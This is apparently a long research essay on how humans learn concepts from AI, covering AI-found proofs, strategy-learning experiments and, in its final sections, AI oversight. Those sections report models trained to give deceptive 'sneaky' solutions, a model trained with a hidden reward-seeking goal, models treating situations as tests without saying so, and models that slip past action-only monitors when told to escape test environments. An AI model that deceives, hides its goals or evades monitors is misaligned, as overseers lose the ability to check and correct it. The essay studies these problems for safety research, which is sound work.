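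Letovsky proposes length as one measure of how comprehensible a proof is, counting only what it adds to a shared library. Length is easy to calculate, and a person is more likely to understand 76,000 lines than 17 million. But the edition that Sernau and colleagues call readable is about four times as long as the compact one, so past a certain point, shortening a proof evidently makes it harder to read. Letovsky accepts that other criteria may matter too.

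Fluent explanations by language models, like their chess commentary, may look better than they are. Idrissi (2026), who uses the models extensively in mathematical research, says in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* that they write poorly, spending several paragraphs on elementary details and mentioning the key point only in passing. They can also surround a single mistake with so much sensible mathematics that only an expert would find it.

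Rubinstein's page lists the versions' lengths and the checks they passed, but no test of how well readers understood them. A suitable test would be to have mathematicians study one version and then apply its ideas to a problem it doesn't discuss. For Claude's matrix algorithm, they could try to predict which other problems it speeds up and explain why it doesn't work for four numbers. Comparing readers of Claude's original proof with readers of the two simplified papers would show how much the rewriting had helped.

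Aaronson expects that reconstructing the ideas in the Riemann proof will probably take years. People may understand the main strategy sooner, since an outline and a far shorter proof appeared in the first week. But Claude did most of the work of shortening the code, and how fast Claude can do this is weak evidence of how quickly mathematicians can learn from the result.

### Is a correct proof enough?

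In September, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) asked in *After Math* whether AI was about to "solve" mathematics, as people say it has solved chess and Go. After the Riemann proof, they argued in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that it had not. They think a proof has to be intelligible, shareable among mathematicians, and a source of insight, because it should let people see for themselves that a theorem is true. Someone who can't follow the Riemann code has to trust a proof checker instead.

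Mathematicians already take much on trust, as De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a central theorem of algebra, fills tens of thousands of pages, and Quanta Magazine reported that no one had fully understood it. The company Axiom Math found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers when it had AI write a formal proof. But people wrote those papers, so someone had understood each part, whereas there may be large parts of the Riemann proof that no one has yet understood.

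A correct proof is also useful before anyone understands it. Pagel points out that mathematicians have spent a century proving results that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". All of these now hold without the condition. So calling such a proof an "empty triumph" goes too far. Idrissi argues more convincingly that knowing a statement is true can be enormously valuable, but that the work isn't finished until someone understands why.

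In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), written several months before the Riemann proof, the mathematician David Bessis argues that the real product of mathematics is understanding. For example, one of his best theorems was easy to prove once he had found the right definitions, which was the hard part. He never formally published the paper, but the definitions appeared in a 700-page book and helped him solve a well-known problem. The profession rewards people for proving difficult theorems, which used to be a reasonable sign that they had developed new ideas. That sign becomes unreliable if AI can produce theorems without giving anyone the ideas.

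This is why the number of solved problems is a poor measure of what people have learned. But Bessis's example also shows that good definitions and theorems often develop together, and an AI proof may contain definitions as useful as his. The new code in the Unique Games proof might be such a definition.

András Juhász, a co-author of the 2021 work on knots, disagrees with mathematicians who want to keep some problems off limits to AI. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he argues that research should increase public knowledge and understanding, whoever makes the discoveries. Nobody would accept cancer researchers delaying a cure because they valued the search. He adds that people can study and generalise the techniques in a readable AI proof. This last point applies well to the matrix algorithm. The Riemann proof came out a month after his essay, and it will support the point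 only once people have a readable version.

Juhász and Bessis agree that understanding matters and differ mainly in emphasis. Juhász worries that people will refuse useful discoveries, while Bessis worries that the profession will lose its means of recognising those who create understanding. Producing more AI proofs would address Juhász's concern but not Bessis's.

In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson gives a practical reason for people to understand the proofs. He knows of no direct practical uses for OpenAI's October results, but he has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find many uses for them, some practical. He also notes that people could leave both the understanding and the applications to AI. This has partly happened with 3SUM, where AI agents helped simplify the algorithm and apply it to other problems. If such agents improve, they could keep finding new uses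 without anyone learning the ideas behind them.

Whether people learn the concepts in AI proofs will depend partly on who has the time and incentive to explain them. Bessis quotes the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who dismissed exposition as work for "second-rate minds". Grant Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos, proposes in *If math is more than proof* (2026) that universities and journals instead give academic credit for a new and compelling "motivated explanation", much as they have for a proof of an open problem.

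## Experiments on whether people learn and pass on machine-found strategies

Top experts are few and busy, so studies of what they learn from machines tend to be small, like the one with four grandmasters. With ordinary people, researchers can run much larger experiments, assign participants to groups at random and test them without the machine. These experiments usually have to use simple games that people can learn in minutes, but researchers can calculate the best strategy for such a game and score people by their results instead of their agreement with a machine.

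### A strategy that starts with losses

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, tested whether people would keep using a machine's strategy after the machine was removed. Their 1,155 online participants collected points by making ten moves through a network of 12 locations joined by 30 links. Each link was worth between −50 and +400 points, and participants saw a location's outgoing links only when they got there. They could collect 200 points on many moves without taking a loss, but could reach the 400-point links only by losing 50 points at least three times.

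In the best case, the two strategies compare as follows:

| Total points after | 3 moves | 6 moves | 7 moves | 10 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining 200 every time | 600 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| Three losses, then 400 every time | −150 | 1,050 | 1,450 | 2,650 |

The better strategy is behind in total reward until the seventh move. A small neural network found it by deep Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate the total reward that will follow each possible move. The network saw no more of the board at a time than people did and, like them, it first learned to avoid losses. But it played 20,000 practice games in about five minutes, while a person played six.

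The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three players in the first generation were trained machines. All the other players were human. From the second generation on, each person saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from, without knowing which were machines. On each of four networks, they watched that player's solution, repeated it, tried the network themselves and got feedback. They then solved four new networks alone, and the next generation learned from those solutions.

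Of the 600 people in the all-human populations, only one discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. People learned it in all 15 mixed populations and kept it to the end in nine. The second generation in the mixed populations, which could learn directly from machines, scored about 405 points more than its counterpart in the all-human populations. The fifth generation scored about 229 more, so over half of the advantage remained after three further rounds of people learning from people.

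This is strong evidence of transfer, because people used the strategy on new networks without help and did better than a randomly assigned comparison group. But a population counted as having kept the strategy if its best player averaged over 2,000 points in every generation, even if most of the other players had not learned it. Only about 30% to 50% of people in the later mixed generations mentioned accepting losses when they described their approach.

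The strategy was also new only to people with a few minutes' experience. Chess players have known for centuries that an early sacrifice can bring a later advantage. The researchers had to search for a task of suitable difficulty. In pilot experiments, people either found the strategy without machines or, when it required a long and exact sequence of moves, could not learn it and pass it on. The final experiment therefore confirms that some strategies are hard to find but easy to learn, though it can't show how many of AlphaZero's strategies are like that.

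### An advantage that disappeared

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers had a much less encouraging result. Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, arranged 177 participants in chains of eight. Each person watched the previous player's solution to a network, then had 15 seconds to enter their own eight moves through the same network. In half the chains, an algorithm replaced the second player.

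People tend to stop considering a path once it includes a large loss. The researchers gave the algorithm the opposite tendency, but adjusted it to play about as well as a person overall. On networks where avoiding large losses lowers people's scores, the player right after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than the corresponding player in an all-human chain. The next player's advantage was 13 points, which could have been due to chance, and later players had no advantage.

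One reason is that people copied about 17% fewer moves from the algorithm's solutions than from other people's, after allowing for the solutions' scores. They did not know which solutions came from the algorithm, so distrust of machines can't be the cause. They also copied fewer moves from human solutions that contained more large losses, so they seem to have dropped good moves because the moves looked bad.

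People in the 2026 experiment avoided losses too, but the machine was far better than they were, and they could choose whom to learn from. They also practised the same strategy on four networks with feedback. Participants in the 2022 experiment saw a solution to one network only once, so the solution that disappeared was more a set of moves than a concept. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell which differences allowed the strategy to survive.

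### A tutor that corrects how people plan

Neither of these experiments included a teacher. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022) built a tutor for a game in which a player moves a spider three steps from the centre of a web to its edge. Each location hides a gain or loss of $2 or $4 at the first step, $4 or $8 at the second, and $24 or $48 at the third. Before moving, the player can click on any location and pay $1 to reveal its amount. The clicks give the tutor a record of how the player plans, in addition to the route they take.

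An algorithm calculates the value of every possible click, given what the player already knows:

value of a click = expected value of the best next step after seeing the result − cost of the click.

The best next action may be another click or a move. Suppose the player can make only one click and must choose between two separate routes, each worth $0 on average. If they check the end of one route, they take that route if the amount is positive and the other if it is negative. This earns (24 + 48) / 4 = $18 on average, or $17 after paying for the click. Checking a first step in the same way earns only (2 + 4) / 4 − 1 = $0.50 on average, which is $16.50 less.

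In the full game, the best strategy is to look at the final destinations first and stop as soon as one shows a gain of $48. When a player makes a poor click, the tutor imposes a delay based on how much worse the click was and highlights what the player should have clicked.

Callaway and colleagues compared the tutor to practice alone and to feedback only on the route ("You should have gone left"). Everyone then took a test without feedback. In the scores below, a random route earns 0 and the best strategy, or a close approximation to it, earns 100.

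| Test | Tutor | Feedback on route | Practice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same game | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Longer game, immediately | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| Longer game, a day later | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
| Game with equal ranges at every step | 77.2 | 63.0 | 59.0 |
| Planning a road trip | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

Different people took each test, so the higher score after a day doesn't mean people improved overnight. The tutor for the fourth game taught a different strategy, calculated for that game.

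The road trip was the hardest test of transfer. Participants looked up hotel prices for a trip that had to end in a city with an airport. Prices varied most in those cities, so it again made sense to check the end of the trip first. Nearly everyone who had trained with the tutor had learned to do this in the spider game, but they did it in only 46% of the road trips, compared with 39% after practice alone. They also did it more often than people who had received feedback on their route, but that difference could have been chance. Callaway and colleagues expect even less transfer to real life, because doing both tasks in one sitting made the connection easier to see.

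The main strategy was not very new either. After practice alone, people checked a final destination first in 66% of the test rounds of the original game. The tutor raised this to 98%, so it mostly taught people to be consistent in using an idea that many could find for themselves. The game with equal ranges comes closer to teaching something people would not have found. Without feedback, they used a strategy similar to the calculated one 0.6% of the time. The tutor raised this to 16.8%, a large increase, but people still usually did not use the strategy.

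*Discovering the curriculum with AI* (2024) describes a similar tutor for choosing between projects. People who trained with it scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on the test than people who had no tutor or a dummy one. But with or without the tutor, people switched projects when appropriate in 65% of test trials, so they evidently didn't need the tutor to learn that part of the strategy.

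Building such a tutor for experts would be much harder. The algorithm needs an accurate model of the problem. The tutor also needs to see how the learner is thinking, which is difficult in chess because grandmasters don't click on the moves they consider.

### Choosing one useful tip

*Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021) used the learner's mistakes to select a single piece of advice. In the study's game, a player manages a virtual kitchen by assigning chopping, cooking and plating to a chef, a sous-chef and a server. The aim is to finish four burgers in as few time steps as possible.

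The researchers first recorded people playing without advice. They then considered simple tips that tell the player what to do in certain situations, and estimated how much each would have helped:

benefit of a tip = average over games of Σ [Q(situation, tip's action) − Q(situation, player's action)].

The sum covers the decisions the tip would change. Q is the result of taking an action and then playing perfectly. Suppose one tip corrects a mistake that happens twice a game and wastes half a step each time, while another corrects a mistake that happens in half of all games and wastes four steps. The first saves one step per game and the second saves two, so the algorithm chooses the second. The estimate assumes that following a tip won't greatly change which situations come up later.

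In the main experiment, 2,328 new players received this tip, no tip, or one of two alternatives. One alternative was the tip that earlier players had most often picked from a list as the most helpful. The other came from a simpler program that looked for common differences between people's play and perfect play, regardless of how much those differences hurt their results.

With a full staff, the algorithm's tip was that the chef should never plate. In the last round, 35% of the players who received it played perfectly, compared with 24% to 29% in the other groups. In a harder version, the chef left after two rounds, and the algorithm's tip was that the server should cook twice, although the server cooks slowly. Earlier players had recommended that the server cook only once. In the last round, 19% of players with the algorithm's tip reached the perfect result of 34 steps, compared with less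 than 1% of each other group. Players with the algorithm's tip averaged 37.1 steps, significantly fewer than players with the human-chosen tip or none.

The simpler program's tip, that the sous-chef should plate twice, made people do worse than no tip. Plating twice is part of perfect play, but it happens near the end, when there is little time left to save.

Players who received the algorithm's tip also adopted parts of the best strategy that weren't in the tip, such as having the server chop once. This suggests they understood something about why the strategy worked. But the tip stayed on the screen in every round that counted, and the harder kitchen did not change again, so the experiment didn't test whether people could manage without the tip or apply the idea to a different kitchen.

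The method could help experts because it identifies important mistakes that one sentence can correct. It would need records of experts' own mistakes, though, because a professional probably already knows the tip that corrects a beginner's most damaging mistake.

### What made a strategy learnable

People could state all the main strategies briefly: accept early losses, check the final destinations first, let the server cook twice. But a short statement was not enough to pass a strategy on. When the kitchen had a full staff, earlier players correctly recommended "Strategically leave some workers idle" but didn't say which workers or when. A statement wasn't necessary either, since the players in the 2026 populations saw only one another's moves and scores.

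Visible benefit seems to have mattered more in that study. About 87% of participants chose to learn from the best scorer available to them, and 90% of people in the second generation of the mixed populations chose a machine. In a simulation in the study's 2025 preprint, *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, learners picked someone at random, and the machines gave later generations no lasting advantage. In the published version's simulation, good strategies were also harder to keep when scores were very noisy. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (2026), the study showed the conditions under which people adopt machine strategies. But the main experiment met all the proposed conditions at once, so the evidence on visible benefit comes mainly from the simulations. If the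 simulations are right, poker players and doctors will find it harder than these participants did to recognize and keep good machine strategies, because luck hides the value of a good bluff and survival data take years to collect.

In the kitchen experiment, people most resisted strategies that went against their habits. More people followed the human-chosen tip than the algorithm's, even though the human-chosen one was wrong. Some ignored the algorithm's tip because the server was so slow, and one tried it twice, did badly both times and gave up. Bastani and colleagues point out in the 2025 journal version that even good advice can make someone's results worse if they don't adjust the rest of their plan. However, the share of people following the algorithm's tip more than doubled over four rounds. Several said they had dismissed it at first but changed their minds after trying it.

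Practice with feedback has the best experimental support, because Callaway and colleagues varied the feedback. In a separate experiment, people scored 87.5 after training with both the delays and the information about what to click, compared with 75.8 after practice alone. Scores after training with only the information (71.8) or only the delays (77.7) did not differ significantly from those after practice alone. Immediate, correct advice about what people should have done was therefore not enough by itself.

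In another experiment, Callaway and colleagues found that people kept using the strategy they had learned from the tutor's feedback even in a game where it was no longer especially effective. Lessons for experts should therefore include cases where the new idea fails, such as positions where AlphaZero would reject a sacrifice that resembles one it has just played.

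## Could such teaching keep human overseers able to understand stronger systems?

Players, doctors and mathematicians use machine concepts in their own work. Overseers need them to judge whether a system's decisions are acceptable, which becomes harder as the system's abilities move further beyond theirs. The hope that teaching could help them rests on five claims:

1. Researchers can extract the concepts behind a system's decisions.
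2. People can learn those concepts.
3. People who have learned them judge new decisions better.
4. The lessons cover the decisions that matter, including any the system would hide.
5. Teaching keeps pace as systems improve.

If each claim had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 33%. The claims aren't independent, though, and partial success would still be useful. An overseer who learns to recognise one dangerous habit of a system is better off even without understanding the rest of it. But overseers who want to rely mainly on their own understanding need all five claims to be true.

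### Extracting concepts from large models

Extracting concepts was comparatively easy in chess because AlphaZero's search rated every plan, whereas much of what language models do comes with no such rating. Schut and colleagues could use the ratings to contrast a good plan with a worse one, and their filters still removed more than 98% of the candidate concepts.

The companies with the best access to large language models have also become less ambitious about interpretability. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of the mechanisms inside the company's models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that such an account has proved difficult, and that the team now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*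 (2025).

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is much more hopeful in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Researchers once found single units in an image network that responded to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many concluded that networks pack concepts together almost arbitrarily. Cammarata attributes the mixed responses to ordinary design flaws in that network. Almost none of the units in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in a better-designed network of the same size trained on the same data. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that people can now understand most units even in models with trillions of weights.

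Even if that is right, a unit is easy to interpret when a person recognises what it responds to, which favours concepts people already have. A unit that represents something no expert knows could be one of the exceptions, or could resemble a familiar concept so closely that people mislabel it.

Another approach translates activations into text without first working out the mechanism. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of a language model. The first writes a description of a set of activations, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for a close match, so the description has to carry much of the information. When the researchers used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where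 the model treated a situation as a test without mentioning it.

The training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or understandable to people. The two copies could develop a private code, in which a phrase helps to rebuild the activations but misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now uses such tools as the basis for monitors on its models, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. Researchers can extract some useful facts from a large model, but they are far from being able to extract the concepts behind its decisions in general.

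### Lessons from the model itself

People may also be unable to learn a concept even after someone has extracted it. Participants in Brinkmann and colleagues' pilot experiments could not pass on strategies that were too long and exact, and some machine concepts may be too complicated for anyone to learn.

When people fail to learn a concept, it is hard to tell whether they can't learn it or were taught it badly. The four grandmasters saw fixed lines of moves and could not ask questions. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the model should do the teaching. In agentic interpretability, a language model holds a long conversation with a person, tracks what they understand, and volunteers explanations, while the person learns to predict how the model behaves.

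In one thought experiment, a version of AlphaZero can talk. It finds out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvring. It then introduces a concept under a made-up name such as "super_chess_37", designs puzzles around it and answers the player's questions. Researchers would then test the player by asking whether the concept applies in new positions and comparing the answers with the machine's. If the machine can't supply an answer, they could instead measure something such as whether the player's Elo rating rises.

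No experiments have tested the proposal yet, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge its problems. Models often can't explain their own behaviour, just as native speakers often can't state the grammar they use. Results are also hard to repeat because every conversation is different. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of human learners during development, but this could be misleading, because in Cui and colleagues' chess puzzles, the descriptions that most helped a language model were not clearly the best ones for people.

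The made-up name follows the proposal by Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim to coin new words for machine concepts. They add a new word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the numbers that represent it. A good new word should be general enough to reuse but specific enough to be informative.

In their demonstrations, one new word controlled the length of the model's answers and another made the answers more varied. Both are human concepts that the researchers taught to the model, so the demonstrations don't show that a person can learn a machine concept this way. A new word makes a concept easy to refer to, but its meaning is still a list of numbers. A person would have to learn it from examples and conversation, as a foreigner learns the Korean word *jeong*.

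So far, people have clearly learned only simple patterns from machines, such as rings of stones, tumour cells beside fat, and early losses that lead to larger gains later. Conversation might help people learn more complex patterns, since they learned more from Callaway and colleagues' tutor, which responded to each mistake, than from practice alone.

### Does learning a concept improve judgement?

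Most of the experiments tested whether people could use a strategy themselves, whereas an overseer has to decide whether to accept what a system has done. The two skills overlap, because a chess player who has learned when a sacrifice works can also tell when someone else's sacrifice fails.

However, an overseer who learns a system's concepts may also learn its mistakes. For example, someone who judged the safety of a group exactly as KataGo does would approve the moves that led it to lose a ring of stones. Lessons for overseers should therefore include the system's known errors.

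Another way to help overseers is to change the system's answers instead of teaching the overseers anything. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained language models to write solutions that are easy to check. They call this property legibility. A large model, the prover, solves school mathematics problems, and a smaller one, the verifier, estimates whether each solution is correct. The training alternates between two steps:

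1. The verifier learns to tell correct from incorrect solutions, using examples from provers in earlier rounds.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.

A prover can't make up for failing at its role by convincing the verifier. A helpful prover, for example, earns more for a correct solution that the verifier rates at 0.2 than for an incorrect one that it rates at 0.9. Real networks only approximate the ideal, in which the helpful prover is always correct and always accepted, and no sneaky prover of the same kind can get an incorrect solution accepted.

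Kirchner and colleagues first showed why such training might be necessary. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, its accuracy rose but people found its solutions harder to check. OpenAI's announcement reports that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones. With the new training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately over the rounds. But the helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model rewarded only for correctness, a drop in performance the researchers call a legibility tax.

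People also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, which contained increasingly subtle errors. Because the same training improved both explanation and deception, an overseer would need to be sure which role the model was playing. The experiment is good evidence that solutions a small model can check are also easier for people to check. However, its problems had known answers and people could have solved them with more time, so it leaves open what happens when the overseer could never have solved the problem.

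*Deception Chess*, a series of informal games that LessWrong users organised, comes closer to that situation. A player receives suggestions from stronger players, knowing that some of these advisers want the player to lose. In the first game, the player had one honest adviser and two deceptive ones, and faced the chess program Komodo 12. In the second, the player was new to chess and faced a program with an official rating of 1400. Such games could show what it is like to weigh arguments that one can't fully check, but two games with different players and opponents are not enough to estimate how often people get fooled. The organiser later proposed using separate puzzles with anonymous suggestions, which would produce many more decisions per hour.

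Larger experiments on advice have given mixed results. In a 2022 study cited by Kirchner and colleagues, Parrish and colleagues found that reading a debate did not make time-limited judges more accurate. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that human judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who was honest only half the time. Neither study tested whether judges do better if they first learn the advisers' concepts.

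### What the lessons might leave out

A machine teacher might leave something out of a lesson to hide it, or it might do so without any plan to deceive, because of how people trained it. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center described this difficulty in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021).

In one example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The system's activations may contain the information that the diamond is gone, but the owner sees only the picture. So the owner trains a second network, the reporter, to answer "Is the diamond still there?" from the system's activations. The training examples come from cases where the owner is confident of the answer.

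The reporter could learn to translate what the activations contain about the diamond, or it could learn to predict what a person watching the camera would believe.

| Situation | Translates the activations | Predicts the person's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place, camera working | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond gone, camera working | No | No |
| Diamond gone, camera fooled | No | Yes |

Both rules give perfect answers in the first two situations, so training on those situations can't distinguish the rules. If the third situation gets into the training data, the owner will probably label it "yes", which rewards the wrong rule. Adding more examples of the same kind doesn't help.

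A model trained to teach by earning high ratings from its students or matching experts' judgements may learn to present whatever those people find convincing. Its lessons would then seem clear and sensible but leave out the cases where the experts are wrong.

One response is to look for knowledge in the activations without using human labels. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues searched for a direction in a language model's activations that gives consistent answers to a statement and its negation. If the direction gives the statement a probability p and the negation a probability q, their method minimises

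(p + q − 1)² + (the smaller of p and q)².

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The second keeps the direction from assigning a probability of 0.5 to everything. For example, the terms add up to 0.01 when p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, but to 0.25 when p = q = 0.5. The method beat asking the models directly by 4% on average across six models and ten sets of questions.

But checking for consistency can't show which of the two rules a reporter has learned, because a person's mistaken beliefs can be consistent too. Someone fooled by the picture would give "the diamond is there" a probability of 0.9 and "the diamond is not there" 0.1, which is just as consistent as the truth.

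Kim and colleagues accept that conversation may be the wrong tool if a model deceives people successfully, and they recommend direct inspection for high-stakes uses. They also propose combining the two by questioning a model while suppressing or strengthening parts of its network, then checking whether its explanations fit the changes. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with interventions it did not control. The idea is sensible, but they have not tested it.

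There is some evidence that people can find a hidden goal in a language model. In a blind exercise at Anthropic, one team trained a model to seek high scores from reward models (programs that score answers during training), even where those scores were wrong. Four other teams investigated the model without knowing this, and three uncovered the goal. Their methods included examining the network's internal features, trying to provoke revealing behaviour and searching the training data. The result is encouraging, but the teams knew they were looking for a defect that someone had planted.

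Meanwhile, overseers are losing one of their best sources of information. Many developers monitor an AI system by having another one read its actions and written reasoning. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) draws on 25 expert interviews to describe how this and other kinds of oversight could become less effective. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that published the report, has since tested newer models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

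The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better at controlling what that reasoning reveals when asked to. When researchers told them to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. Lindsey mentions similar trends in models from Anthropic and OpenAI. These trends strengthen the case for overseers who understand what goes on inside a model, but they also leave overseers less written reasoning to learn from.

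### Can teaching keep up?

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures their progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer set of tasks.

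If that rate continues, the horizon will grow by a factor of 2^(m/3.6) in m months:

| Time needed to extract concepts and teach them | Growth in the time horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times |
| 1 year | 10 times |
| 2 years | about 100 times |

Research on teaching has been slower than any of these. DeepMind introduced AlphaZero in 2017, and the study in which grandmasters learned from it appeared in 2023. If AlphaZero had been in active use and improving at today's rate, its overseers would have been studying an obsolete version.

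The comparison is limited because a time horizon doesn't measure how many concepts a model uses. A model may finish a task twice as long by doing more steps of a familiar kind, which gives an overseer more to read but no new concepts to learn. Progress is also uneven. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Experts can still correct the models in such areas and have less need to learn from them.

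Some lessons, such as the natural slope of a knot or a sign that predicts cancer survival, will also remain useful however good the next system is. Overseers often need to know a particular system's weaknesses, but that knowledge goes out of date faster. Pelrine's method, for example, became much less reliable after the repairs to KataGo.

Dividing the work among specialists would help for a while. Suppose 5,000 concepts matter, each takes eight hours to learn, and 100 overseers each study for 400 hours a year. They can learn all 5,000 in the first year, 50 per person. If the number of concepts then doubles every year, there will be 40,000 by the fourth year, and the overseers will have learned only 20,000. Each will know 200, so there may be no overseer who fully understands a decision that draws on several areas. These figures are made up, but overseers who study a fixed number of hours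 a year will eventually fall behind if the number of concepts keeps doubling.

Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, propose that developers build systems that do AI research together with people, from choosing problems to analysing results, so that people's understanding improves along with the systems instead of having to catch up. They argue that this would be faster as well as safer than letting AI systems improve themselves alone. The claim about speed is the weak point of their argument, which they don't support with experiments. They expect AI to overtake people in more and more areas, and once it does, waiting for the human partner would slow the research down. A developer in a close race would then have to accept the delay to preserve people's understanding.

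Other researchers are designing explanations for AI systems to read. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) uses AI agents to develop statistical models that language models can interpret easily, and finds that agents perform better on later tasks when they use models with higher interpretability scores. It does not establish how well people can understand these models. AI systems could read such explanations far faster than people can learn from lessons, but people would then have to trust those systems.

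### How much to rely on it

People who accept these facts can still disagree about how much overseers should depend on teaching. One view would make it the main safeguard. The researcher Chris Olah suggested using advanced AI as a microscope, an idea Evan Hubinger described in 2019. Developers would train a model but never let it act. They would study what it had learned about the world, and people would use that knowledge to make their own decisions. The work on knots went roughly this way, since the mathematicians no longer needed the network's predictions once they had found the natural slope.

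This plan avoids much of the danger of a system acting on hidden goals, because the system takes no actions. But extraction and learning must work even better, since any knowledge that people can't absorb goes unused. The plan also means giving up the work that AI agents do, which companies are unlikely to accept while their competitors use agents.

The opposite view is that teaching is too slow to matter, because the developer has replaced the system by the time researchers have found a concept, written a lesson and tested it. On this view, researchers should work instead on monitors that don't need a human expert, and Anthropic's new priorities partly reflect this. But somebody still has to decide whether the monitors are good enough. If nobody understands what the monitored systems are doing, that decision rests on test results, and some models already recognise when they are being tested.

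The third view, that teaching is one aid among several, fits the evidence best. Kim and colleagues roughly hold this view, since they would leave the most dangerous cases to direct inspection. A small group of overseers could learn the concepts that matter for a few recurring, high-stakes decisions, along with the system's known errors, while monitors, readable solutions and formal proofs cover the rest. This requires much less of researchers and learners than the full five-claim argument. It still depends on the claim with the least direct testing, that people who have learned a concept make better overseers.

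### An experiment with overseers

Chess would be a good place to test this, because Schut and colleagues' puzzles are public and engines can check the answers. Researchers could randomly assign strong club players to two groups. One group would study a concept from AlphaZero, including positions where the concept fails. The other would spend the same time on AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions, so both groups would get used to its style.

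Everyone would then act as an overseer. For each new position, they would see a proposed move with a persuasive argument for it, then accept or reject the move. Half of the moves would be sound. The rest would look like good examples of the concept but lose, as AlphaZero's queen sacrifice would if Black's pawn were on h7 instead of h6. A long search by a different engine would determine which moves were sound.

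The researchers should report the two kinds of move separately, because a lesson could simply make people more trusting. The table shows some possible results.

| Group | Accepts sound moves | Accepts bad moves | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated lesson | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Concept lesson, if it only increases trust | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Concept lesson, if it improves judgement | 80% | 30% | 75% |

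To have an 80% chance of detecting a smaller improvement, from 60% to 70% correct, each group would need to make about 360 independent judgements, or 20 from each of 18 people. But one person's judgements tend to resemble each other, so about twice as many people would be safer.

Two additions would make the results more relevant to AI oversight. Each player could judge half of the positions with advice from an automatic monitor, to test whether trained people improve on the monitor's judgments. A month later, the players could judge moves by a newer engine, to test how well the lesson applies to a different system.

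A version with language models could follow the design of Anthropic's blind exercise. Researchers would plant different hidden goals in several models and randomly assign auditors to two groups. One group would get lessons on how those models represent relevant concepts, and the other would get equally long lessons on general auditing. The researchers would then compare how often each group found the hidden goal and how often it reported one in a model that had none.
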